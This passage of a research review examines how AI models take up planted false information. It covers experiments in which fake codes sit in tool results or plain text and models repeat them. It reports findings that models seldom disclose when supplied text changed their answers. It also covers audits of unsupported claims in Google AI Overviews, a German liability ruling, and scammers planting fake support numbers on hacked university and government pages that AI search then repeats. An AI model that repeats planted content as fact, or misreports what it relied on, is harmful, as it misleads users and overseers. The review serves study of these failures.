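| 1 | Assistant message | 0 of 22 |
| 1 | Tool result | 14 of 24 |
| 1 | Tool result with an "unchecked" label | 15 of 24 |
| 2 (13 August) | Assistant message | 0 of 24 |
| 2 | Tool result | 7 of 24 |
| 3 (14 August) | Tool result | 57 of 60 |
| 3 | Plain text that the user had announced | 60 of 60 |

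The first study was exploratory. Bronder registered the prediction for the second in advance, and the result confirmed it. If the two kinds of message had the same effect, a gap that large in that direction would occur by chance about once in 200 attempts. But the effect halved in four days, for reasons Bronder could not identify, and its size also varied with the planted word. In the first study, Opus 5 adopted SABLE from the plain tool result 8 times out of 8, but AMBER only twice out of 8.

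The studies are weak evidence that a claim gains authority by arriving through a tool, because they compared the tool result with an assistant message that had no more effect than leaving the code out altogether. The user had also asked for a specific record, and only the tool result supplied it.

The third study tested the tool result against a stronger alternative. In the first message, the user told the model to inspect two records, one that the tool would return and one that would follow directly after it in plain text. One record contained the false code, and the other described a different item. Opus 5 gave the false code in all 60 trials when it was in the plain text and in 57 of 60 when it was in the tool result. This contradicted Bronder's prediction that the model would give the false code more often when it was in the tool result.

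So a false code could be effective without coming from a tool. A more likely explanation is that Opus 5 uses text that the user has identified as material for the task, whatever kind of message contains it. The studies do not prove this, because the third also changed the system message and put both records in the same message as the question. They also do not show that tool results and plain text are equivalent, because both rates were close to 100% and the experiment could not have detected a modest advantage for the tool. Kawada and Kellis found such an advantage over a user's sentence, but they tested smaller models on arithmetic.

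Bronder's result is also relevant to Kumar and Chopra's. Their "verified source" note was in the same prompt as the question, so a model could take it as information the user had supplied for the answer. When they later moved the endorsement into a block presented as a retrieved document, it still had an effect, but a much smaller one. Qwen3.5 answered wrongly 84.9% of the time with the note and 41.0% with the document, while GPT-OSS did so 98.4% and 70.3% of the time.

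### Why the "unchecked" label did not clearly help

In the first study, one version of the tool result had ten extra fields, including one that gave the record's support status as "unchecked" and another containing the words "retrieval is not verification". Opus 5 still gave the false code 15 times out of 24, compared with 14 without the extra fields.

Bronder also ran 12 trials for each version in which the planted code happened to be correct. Opus 5 used the correct code 11 times without the label and only 3 times with it. Nothing in the conversation distinguished a correct record from a false one, so the label could only by chance have discouraged the use of correct records but not false ones. It therefore makes more sense to combine the trials with correct and false code. Opus 5 used the record in 25 of 36 cases without the label and in 18 of 36 with it. The label may have made the model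 somewhat more cautious about every record, though a difference of this size could also be chance.

At most, the label "unchecked" could make a model more cautious about every record here. It is true of correct and false records alike, so it gives a model a reason to abstain or look for evidence, but no way to tell which records are wrong. The trial also provides little evidence about the effect of the word itself, because Bronder added all ten fields at once and changed the order of the record. Even the unlabelled record had a field reading "INFERRED", and the tool's description warned that its content was not verification.

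### When the model could look up the answer

Opus 5 did not rely on the record when it had better evidence. Bronder also ran a version in which the model could call a second tool that always returned the correct code. It called the tool in all 144 conversations, and every final answer was correct, including in the 96 conversations where the context contained a false code.

This is a favourable case because the lookup was free and never wrong, and the instructions invited the model to use it. Bronder ran this version separately from the others and changed several parts of the prompt, so the result doesn't measure how much the lookup alone contributed.

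An earlier run, which Bronder reports in an appendix and excludes from the main results, turned out very differently. Each conversation asked about several items at once, and the provider's safety system refused 11 of the 36 conversations. A checking tool was again available, but among the items with a false code and an observable answer, the model still gave the false code for 14 of 16 when it came from a tool result, and for 14 of 15 when the tool result was labelled "unchecked".

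### Newer models and retrieved documents

Zhou and colleagues tested the newest models in these experiments, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1-sol and GPT-5.5, only with suggestions from users, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure". Such suggestions rarely changed an answer across the eleven frontier models in the study. Depending on the model, 0.6–5.9% of wrong suggestions changed the answer on trivia, and 3.1–11.8% did on questions about common misconceptions. These low rates are weak evidence of how the models would respond to source labels, because GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 also resisted users but accepted many wrong answers from a "verified source".

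Asking a model what it relied on does not reliably reveal whether supplied text changed its answer. Zhou and colleagues told each model to end its answer with a line naming any supplied information the answer depended on. When a suggestion had changed the answer, Claude Opus 5.5 named it 10% of the time and GPT-6.1-sol 17%. GPT-5.5 named it in 55% of such cases, but also in 23% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged the neutral system note almost every time, whether or not it had affected the answer, so a reader could not have used the acknowledgement to tell whether it had.

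There is less evidence about real retrieved documents. Kumar and Chopra's document block imitated the format of a retrieval system, but they did not run a search. Zhou and colleagues tested smaller models on 46 questions with retrieved documents that included misinformation, but the documents changed too few answers to evaluate. *AuthorityBench* (2026) provides material for a larger test, with 120 yes/no questions and retrieved documents of varying authority.

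*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) tests models in a setting closer to the way people use these systems. When researchers swapped the prestige information attached to papers but left the content unchanged, the models changed 39.2% of their recommendations. This result shows sensitivity to the labels but not a preference for prestige, since only 40.9% of the changes favoured the paper that now looked more prestigious. When the researchers instead raised the apparent prestige of a single paper, the models changed fewer recommendations (21.7%), but 68.2% of those changes favoured higher prestige.

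## Do people trust an answer more because it cites sources?

In two of three randomised experiments, people rated AI answers as slightly more trustworthy when the answers cited sources. None of the three measured whether anyone acted on an answer. In later experiments that did, people often followed wrong answers, even with links and a search box on the screen.

### Reference links in AI search

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults AI-generated answers to nine questions on public issues such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan, and ran the study in March and April 2024. They separately measured how often Google searches in seven countries produced an AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results. The rate was 42% in the US and 33% in Brazil.

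The answers came from Google's own AI search. Each participant saw one of six displays, all with the same text. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a seven-point scale, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings. They also asked whether participants would share the answer with a friend. The table shows the change in points compared with a plain AI answer without links.

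| Display | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Reference links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Coloured highlighting of uncertainty | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Percentage of users who found it helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Same text presented as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |

Links do raise trust, but by less than a tenth of the typical spread in ratings. To test the effect of bad links, Li and Aral replaced one link in some answers. The new link was broken in five of the questions and led to an irrelevant page in two. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which could be chance. This is fairly good evidence that people did not notice or did not mind the broken links, but the estimate for irrelevant pages is too imprecise to be useful. Its margin of error (about 0.13 points either way) is larger than the benefit of having links at all.

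Green highlighting meant that Google had found content similar to the statement, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Trust was 0.34 points lower when an answer had only orange marks than when it had both colours. If about half the ratings came from each version, people trusted answers with both colours about as much as unmarked ones. Lower trust is not necessarily a bad result here, because Li and Aral put the orange marks on claims that other web pages contradicted.

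### Citations chosen at random

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ten questions of their own. ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, and the study's website added zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links from a web search for the answer, while others got unrelated links taken from earlier participants' questions.

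On a ten-point scale, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for demographics, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and that the gain was 0.27 points smaller, or about 0.13, when the citations were random. They conclude that even random citations increase trust, but a difference of 0.13 between groups of roughly a thousand ratings could easily be due to chance, because individual ratings varied by more than two points.

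It is also unclear why random citations would do worse than relevant ones, because participants rarely checked them. Each citation was a bare number, and its web address appeared only when someone moved the mouse over it. Participants did this for 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). Those who checked a random citation did not rate later answers lower. Part of the gap between random and relevant citations may therefore be a chance difference between the two groups.

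Ding and colleagues found that participants who checked citations gave lower trust ratings. The study recorded mouse movements and not visits to the source page, so it doesn't show that reading a source reduces trust. Doubt may equally have come first and led people to check, as the researchers' theory predicts.

The third experiment found no clear benefit from citations. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 US users of generative AI a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some screenshots had source icons under the answer. People who saw the icons did not rate the answer as significantly more accurate or trustworthy than those who saw neither icons nor confidence marks. Icons on a screenshot are a weaker cue than links that people can open, which may explain why the result differs from those of the other two studies.

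Citations could increase trust in an answer partly because readers already trust the publishers cited. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a study in which participants scanned citations for names such as CNN or the New York Times, often without clicking. Some reasoned that if they could trust CNN, they could trust what the AI was telling them, but this holds only if the answer matches the cited article.

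### Do people trust AI search less than ordinary search?

Li and Aral report that, on average, people trust AI search results less than traditional ones. If so, a few links might only offset a general distrust of AI. But the gap in trust was only 0.04 points, and it failed one of their own checks. When they randomly shuffled which display each participant was counted under, a gap at least that large appeared in 27% of 500 shuffles. The effect of reference links passed the same check, as did the larger gap in willingness to share.

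The "ordinary search" condition showed the AI-generated text formatted as a Google featured snippet, with a statement that AI had not created it, instead of an ordinary page of results. The comparison therefore measures how people react to being told that AI wrote something. The AI answers in this comparison had no links, although Google's real ones do. Answers with links scored slightly higher than the "ordinary search" condition, but Li and Aral did not design the study to compare those two.

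In conversation, people may trust AI more than they trust other people. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that participants relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65%. The advisers argued their case in a live chat, so the result may reflect how well the AI argued as much as what people think of AI.

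### Stated trust and reliance

A trust rating records what someone thinks of an answer, not whether they would act on it. Someone on a survey panel who rates an answer about gun control loses nothing if the answer is wrong. Someone who needs their bank's phone number will probably call whichever number the answer gives. They might check it more carefully than the panel member would because money is involved, or less carefully because they are in a hurry. We can't tell which from a 0.09-point change in a trust rating.

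People can also adopt an AI's answers more often without reporting more confidence in them. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people AI answers to medical questions and tested several ways of marking uncertainty. When the display marked uncertain words, people adopted the AI's answer 73% of the time, compared with 67% without marking. Their stated confidence in the AI's answers did not differ significantly.

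### How often do people check?

In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 US adults who use AI at least monthly, 95% said they verified some but not all answers, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. Surveys like this give little indication of whether someone checked a particular answer. In *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), 52% of the company staff surveyed said they never or rarely clicked the sources in answers from an AI tool they used at work.

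People vary greatly in how often they check a chatbot's answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment with six questions in which 82 participants consulted sources outside the chatbot for every question and 63 never did. This split, which an average would hide, suggests that checking is partly a personal habit, so a better display of sources might have little effect on people who never look at them.

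Evidence from live search suggests the same. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) quotes a finding that Google users are less likely to click a link when the page has an AI summary. Some of those users probably didn't click because the summary answered their question, so the finding does not show how many accepted something false.

### How often do people follow wrong answers?

Villavicencio and colleagues showed people eight answers, half of them wrong, with links and a Google search panel next to each. When the answers had no uncertainty marks, people accepted about half of the wrong ones and more than 80% of the right ones. Each question had only two possible answers, so someone guessing at random would also have accepted half of the wrong ones. People could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but they got only about two-thirds of the questions right even though they could easily check the web.

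In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked 3,132 people across five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. An AI model almost always got these questions wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, they declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% when they could ask it for advice.

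In the last experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as a search summary does. The rate at which people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%. When participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, it fell from 39% to 7%, so money made people only a little more cautious. In the experiment that also measured confidence, with no money at stake, people who could use AI were right 10% of the time, compared with 28% for people who could not. Yet average confidence was 76 among people who could use AI and 30 among those who could not.

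These figures show that an available answer can stop people from admitting that they don't know. They do not measure how often AI misleads people in daily life, because Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose a weak model and difficult questions. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports a similar problem with reasoning puzzles in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people. Faulty AI answers lowered accuracy both when people were under time pressure and when they had incentives to be right.

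Experience helps people only if they find out when the AI was wrong. Jones and colleagues had participants discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with an AI assistant. Helpful assistants always argued for the right answer, and unhelpful ones always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on helpful assistants 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without that feedback, unhelpful assistants persuaded them 48% of the time and helpful ones 38%.

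These questions were hard. People in a pilot test got 47% right when choosing between two options, so participants often had little knowledge of their own to check the assistant's argument against. Many workplace questions are similar. A clerk cannot tell from memory whether a supplier's new account number is correct, and may learn that it was wrong only when the supplier complains about not being paid.

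### Confidence marks

Confidence marks change what people think of an answer, but the tests so far do not show that they help people spot errors. In their screenshot experiment, Warren and colleagues assigned high and low confidence marks regardless of whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high confidence at 3.77 and those marked low confidence at 3.62. Whether the answer was actually right affected ratings about as much as the mark did, even though one wrong answer gave a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high.

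Villavicencio and colleagues compared three kinds of marks that came from the model itself: a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, and shading on individual words. None improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group, including the one without marks. People who saw scores for each step clicked fewer links and searched the web less, possibly because they treated the scores as a substitute for checking.

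Part of the problem is that people disagree about what confidence means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate. One took a high confidence estimate to mean that the system had already double-checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again.

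### Warnings and links to the exact passage

Google prints a warning below each AI Overview: "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses" (quoted in The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, 2026). None of the experiments described here tested that warning. Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier work by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust. Companies may be reluctant to use blunt disclaimers, because respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) disliked descriptions that focused on AI getting things wrong. One complained having to check the results seemed to defeat the purpose of AI.

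Prompting people to think more critically is another option. *MetaCues* (2026) tested a search tool that did this with 146 people. The tool's users did not click significantly more sources than people using an ordinary version, but they were more confident in the opinions they formed.

Making sources more prominent has also had limited success. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, compared collapsible lists, cards that appear on hover, lists at the foot of the answer, and sidebars aligned with the text. The 394 participants hovered over sources much more in the more visible designs, but seldom clicked on them in any design. Only the sidebar increased the shift in people's agreement with a view. A more visible source can therefore make an answer more persuasive without getting people to read the source.

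Showing the relevant passage removes the need to click. Warren and colleagues' interviewees liked this idea because it would show which part of the answer came from the source. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested it in a tool that extracts data from documents. Participants judged the tool's answers using the full source text, a retrieved passage or an explanation written by a language model. People using the explanations judged answers quickly but were less likely to detect errors. This is a reason to show people the original words rather than more generated text, at least when the original contains the answer.

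### Official records next to generated text

None of these experiments tested a display that visibly separates official records from generated prose. Source icons and links show where an answer supposedly came from, and confidence marks estimate how likely it is to be correct. Neither would show a clerk that a supplier's ticket is still "pending verification". A useful test would show one group of clerks a generated summary that lists the ticket as "approved", next to a status field copied directly from the ticket database that reads "pending verification". A control group would see only the summary and a link to the ticket. The researchers would count how many people in each group held back the payment.

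## How often do AI search summaries state things their sources do not support?

Three 2026 audits of Google's AI Overviews found that between one in nine and about half of claims lacked support in the cited pages. The audits used different questions and standards of support, so the figures don't contradict each other. An unsupported claim may still be true, but the few readers who follow the links cannot confirm it there.

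### Trending searches

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran the largest audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, their software collected trending US queries in 19 categories from Google Trends and entered them into Google in a browser with no search history. The 55,393 searches produced 7,583 overviews (13.7%). Google showed an overview for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others.

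The language model Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning split each overview into single factual claims that made sense on their own. Two people checked 100 overviews by hand and found that the model had picked up 83% of the facts. For an overview about the NFL draft, for example, it listed a separate claim for each of three television channels but missed a fourth, ESPN.

Grok then compared each claim with the full text of every page the overview cited, and gave it one of five labels.

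| Label | Meaning | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page supports it | 7.0% |

The last three labels add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. One overview stated that the Artemis II spacecraft orbits the Moon, but according to a cited page, it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another stated that the ticket site AXS was selling Coachella festival tickets, though none of the cited pages mentioned AXS. Only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim.

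The 11% figure may be too high. The software did not read social media or video pages, although overviews often cite YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. About 60% of the claims labelled incorrect or omitted came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts were also wrongly labelled as unsupported, because the cited pages had often changed by the time the software saved them.

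The estimate may also be too low. Xu and colleagues counted vague support as support. In one of their examples, an overview gave 10:30 p.m. as the expected end of the 2026 Oscars, but the cited page with that time was about the 2025 ceremony. Human reviewers checked only 100 claims, 20 for each label. They agreed with the model on 98, and in both disagreements the model had rated the support too highly. One of these was among the 20 "clear" claims. That label covers 85% of all claims, so even a low error rate there could add several percentage points to the estimate.

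Trending queries are not typical searches either. About half of these concerned sport, and only 74 of the overviews were about health.

### Why accuracy rose while support fell

Oumi, an AI startup, tested Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times with 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of difficult factual questions with known answers. Oumi ran the searches in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded to Gemini 3.

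Accuracy rose from 85% to 91% between the two rounds, but the share of correct answers that were "ungrounded", meaning that the linked pages did not completely support them, rose from 37% to 56%. The table converts the last two percentages into numbers per 1,000 questions, assuming that they hold for all the questions, not only those answered correctly.

| Result per 1,000 questions | October 2025 | February 2026 |
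|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | about 535 | about 400 |
| Correct, with at least one claim unsupported | about 315 | about 510 |
| Wrong | 150 | 90 |

Both trends are possible because the two measures test different things. According to Oumi, accuracy depends only on whether the overview answers the question. An overview counts as fully supported only if the sources support every claim in it, including any extra facts. An overview could therefore give the right year for a museum's opening but not count as fully supported because of an unsupported remark about the architect.

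The newer model may have added more such remarks, answered more questions from what it learned in training, or used pages that the overview did not cite. Oumi cannot tell which, because Google does not disclose the text that Gemini receives for each overview.

Oumi's test was also stricter than Xu and colleagues'. Links in AI Overviews often point to a particular passage, and Oumi compared the overview only with those passages, the page titles and the web addresses. If the support was elsewhere on the same page, the claim counted as unsupported. By this standard, the sources supported 67% of individual claims. Oumi judged the claims with HallOumi++, a model it built with technology it sells, and checked the model by hand on a sample of only 25 accurate overviews.

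Some errors did not depend on how strictly Oumi defined support. One overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the correct year was 1986. Of its three links, a Facebook page gave no opening date, a travel blog was inexact, and a Wikipedia page gave both years. In another case, Google linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as an inductee, but the overview said there was no record of his induction.

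Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a corrected version that Google made. Errors in the answer key could distort the accuracy figures, but they matter much less for the support figures, because comparing an overview with its own sources doesn't require a key.

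The objection about typical searches is stronger, because results on difficult trivia are a poor guide to how often overviews fail on everyday questions. They are an even poorer basis for Oumi's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Oumi applied the error rate to all of Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year, but many searches show no overview.

### Health questions

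The most recent audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), found the least support. In September 2026, the researchers sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians have listed what a good answer to each question should contain and avoid. Google showed an overview for 96.4% of the questions.

About half of the 24,060 statements in these overviews had a citation that the researchers could check. HallOumi, the public predecessor of Oumi's model, rated 47.1% of those statements as supported. Human reviewers were more lenient, so Agnoli and colleagues corrected the estimate to 56.7%, plus or minus about 12 points. Another 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

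| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi, February 2026 | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending US searches | Difficult factual questions | Detailed health questions |
| Text used to check a claim | All pages cited in the overview | The linked passages | The pages cited for that statement |
| Share of checked claims without support | 11% | 33% | 53%, or 43% after correction |

Health was the best-supported category in the trending searches, with 94.8% of claims supported. The HealthBench questions were longer and often described a personal situation, which probably explains part of the gap. The method also matters, because Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited anywhere in the overview. Neither figure represents health searches in general.

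Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against the physicians' lists. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Most of the lost accuracy points were for missing content rather than errors. For 2,065 questions, the physicians had listed specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained at least one. On questions about emergencies, 94.9% of overviews recommended care with suitable urgency.

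How well the sources supported an overview was almost uncorrelated with its medical accuracy (0.01). Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. HallOumi's judgments differed from human reviewers' on 19 of 100 statements. Errors like these would hide a weak relationship, but a strong one would probably have shown up. One explanation is that Gemini writes much of the answer from its training and the system then finds pages to go with it. That would also fit Oumi's results, though neither study can test it.

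AI search tools other than Google's also make claims their sources do not support. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of several models with web access, which found that 50–90% of the material was not fully supported by the cited sources. They also cite an audit that found ChatGPT Search confidently misattributed material in most of the cases tested.

### The Guardian's investigation

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that AI Overviews were giving misleading health advice. In one example, about liver blood tests, missing context could lead people to believe that their results were healthy when they were not. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) reports that Google then removed the overviews for two queries, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests. But ARY News'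 *Google removes AI Overviews for liver tests following report on misleading data* notes that similar queries, such as "lft reference range", could still produce an overview.

Google declined to comment on individual removals but said it makes broad improvements when overviews "miss some context", according to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*. Google also said its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many cases the information was not inaccurate and high-quality websites supported it.

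That reply doesn't address the cases outside the "many". It also doesn't answer the complaint about liver tests, because a range can match a reputable page and still mislead someone it doesn't apply to. The Guardian collected examples but did not measure how common they were.

In a follow-up for the Guardian, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory reports that users saw no disclaimer when they were first shown medical advice. Google had said that the overviews tell people when it is important to seek expert advice or verify the information.

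### Accurate excerpts that mislead

An overview could pass all three audits' support tests and still mislead a patient. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people may draw very different conclusions from a generated answer than from its source pages, even when every statement in the answer is accurate. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, calls such answers "pragmatically misleading". Pragmatics is the study of what people take a statement to mean in context, beyond its literal content.

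Wong and colleagues base the argument on a large set of queries about topics such as disputed diagnoses and the safety of medical procedures. They describe three ways in which accurate material misleads:

- The system takes a fact out of its context. A page might state that complications are rare in healthy adults under 50, and the answer might keep only "complications are rare".
- It leaves out an important source. An answer about a disputed diagnosis can quote its supporters correctly and never mention that most specialists reject it.
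- It reinforces a mistaken assumption in the question. Someone who asks how to treat a condition they don't have may get accurate advice on treating it.

(The examples are invented.) The first problem resembles the loss of "we have not confirmed this yet" from a supplier's file, because the missing words limited what the rest could support. A careful auditor could catch it by checking whether the source supports the claim as broadly as it is worded in the answer. The other two are harder to catch by checking claims one at a time, because each claim matches its source. To catch them, an auditor would have to know what else a patient needed to hear. The physicians' lists in HealthBench provide some of that knowledge, which may be why the overviews did so badly on completeness.

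This doesn't show that patients would do better with a list of links than with a summary. They may also misread the original pages, or choose worse ones. To find out, researchers would have to compare what patients believe and do after using each.

### Who is speaking when the source is a public body?

In one HealthBench question, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake that appeared in none of the pages it cited. If one of those pages had belonged to a national health service, the parent could reasonably have taken the advice as official, even though nobody at the health service had approved it.

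Overviews also combine official and commercial sources into one text. Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five ordinary search results. Compared with those results, the overviews cited commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline more and government health services less. A list of links shows each page under its publisher's name, but a reader of a summary has to work out which publisher each sentence came from and whether the wording is the publisher's or the model's.

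Public bodies also publish generated summaries. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026) is an entry on the Google case in the organisation's incident monitor. Its summary is labelled "[AI generated]", and the OECD asks readers in a notice on the page not to report the information as its official view. Anyone who wrote "the OECD found that AI Overviews endangered cancer patients" would be crediting the OECD with a model's summary of press coverage. The label and notice are clear to someone reading the page, but a search system could retrieve the summary without either. The summary can then appear to be an official finding, even if no attacker has planted false details.

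### Who is legally responsible for the text?

In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the airline's website chatbot had wrongly told a customer that they could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, though its answer linked to a page with the correct rule. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the customer, finding that they had no reason to check one part of the website against another.

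That case concerned a company's statements about its own prices. Search engines summarise other people's pages, and German courts have long given them more protection for that reason. On 28 May 2026, the Regional Court Munich I decided that this protection does not extend to AI Overviews (LG München I, 2026).

Two affiliated publishers brought the case. When someone entered the name of their online shop, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview for that search began with "Yes" and linked the publishers to subscription traps and to companies with which they denied any connection. It cited a law firm's warning, but the warning was about another business and did not mention the publishers. They complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle the complaint at that email address and referred them to an online form. Three weeks later, it asked for more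 information.

Google argued that it only displays other people's information, and so is liable only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The court instead treated the overview as Google's own statement, for several reasons:

- Gemini had evaluated the search results and presented them in new words and under its own headings, beginning with a "Yes" that endorsed the accusation.
- The overview contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court gave this point particular weight.
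- Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting their owners.
- People can use the internet without AI Overviews, whereas they could hardly find anything without ordinary search results.
- The publishers could not sue the linked websites over a claim those sites had never made. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, they might have no remedy against anyone.

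Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that an author is not normally freed from liability just because readers could disprove a statement with further research. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which many people read without reading the article, and added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. The court's reasoning fits the evidence that readers seldom check, although it did not rely on experiments.

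Google might still have been liable if its overview had accurately summarised a false page. Some of the accusations, such as the claim that letters went unanswered, may have come from customer reviews. The court held that Google had adopted these too, because the overview reworded them. It did not decide how it would treat a word-for-word quotation. It also left open whether Google's duty to check begins only when someone complains, since the publishers had complained.

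The decision is an interim injunction, so the court relied on sworn statements and documents instead of a full trial. It treated the alleged connection to the other companies as untrue because the publishers had denied it under oath and Google had offered no substantial evidence to the contrary. The court prohibited Google from repeating most of the accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but rejected two of the publishers' requests and awarded no damages. The ruling concerns harm to the companies that an overview describes, so a patient who relied on a misleading liver-test range would need a different legal claim.

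A German court found that a Google AI Overview contained claims that were on none of the linked pages. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes Google's response that overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web. Google said in June that it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final when *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* appeared that month. The law firm SKW Schwarz compares the ruling with a second German decision that took a different approach. The firm explains that in both decisions, a provider loses much of the protection of a neutral intermediary if people understand the generated text as the provider's own statement.

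## How does planted information come to be shown as official, and can source filters stop it?

Planted information can reach an AI answer from a hacked page on a respected site, or from posts on a subject nobody else has written about. Source filters stop some of it, but the strictest ones also remove much of the honest material. Audits of AI Overviews check for claims the cited pages don't support. A planted claim can pass this check because the cited page does contain it.

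### Fake support numbers on real university and government sites

In July 2026, Swiss International Air Lines changed a flight for six travellers in their 70s and 80s, leaving them too little time to change planes in Zurich. One of them, Marcia Hannon, called the number on the tickets, but it was disconnected. The airline's online chat put her behind 47 other people, and after more than an hour she had not moved up. She searched Google, called the number it displayed and reached a man who offered to change the tickets. He emailed her a card authorisation form with the Swiss logo. Moments after she approved the charge, American Express alerted her to a $4,500 payment to a company unconnected with the airline, which it had flagged as suspicious and not approved.

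The case comes from *The surprising new way scammers are fooling Google and cheating travelers* (2026), an October investigation by Michelle Couch-Friedman, ombudsman of the travel site The Points Guy. She ran her own searches and found false numbers in AI Mode, Google's chat-style search.

| Search | What AI Mode displayed | Where the number came from |
|---|---|---|
| "Swiss Air" | A false number, with advice to ask for a "tier-two claims agent" | A hacked page on the website of the University of California, Merced |
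| "Swiss flight irregularities" | A false number, described as the airline's "Primary US escalation line" | A fertility clinic's hacked website |
| "Royal Caribbean change cruise help" | A false number alongside the real one | A file on the hacked website of a US government health technology office |
| Expedia | A single number for 24-hour support, which was false | Spam hosted on Google.com |

Travel Noire's *Scammers Are Manipulating Google’s AI Search Results To Target Travelers*, a summary of the investigation, gives the source of the Expedia number. Couch-Friedman also found Rutgers University among the top results for nearly every travel question she tried. Fraudsters had uploaded hundreds of files to its site, and she could open them only through Google's links. Rutgers deleted the files after she sent it their addresses, but traces of such pages can stay in search results for days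 or weeks.

She attributes their prominence to the weight that Google gives to .edu and .gov addresses. Such an address shows who runs a website, but not that anyone at the university wrote, approved or knew about a particular file. A citation naming Rutgers would have correctly said where the file was stored, but could still have misled a reader.

AI Mode also hid the best evidence of fraud, which was the file itself. According to Couch-Friedman, anyone who opened it on the government site would have recognised it as spam. But the generated answer repeated the phone number in confident, tidy prose, so a cruise passenger had no reason to open the file.

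The investigation shows that this happens but not how often. It is also unclear whether an AI feature misled Hannon herself. She remembered only that Google had presented the number as valid, and Couch-Friedman did her searches afterwards.

Google told The Points Guy that its systems detect and remove spam, that it keeps strengthening them, and that users should report suspicious results. According to The Indian Express' *Fake customer care numbers may appear in Google AI Overviews, warns report*, Google said earlier that it had added safeguards, and it encouraged people to check phone numbers by running more searches. More searches help only if they find text by a different author.

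### The invented football career

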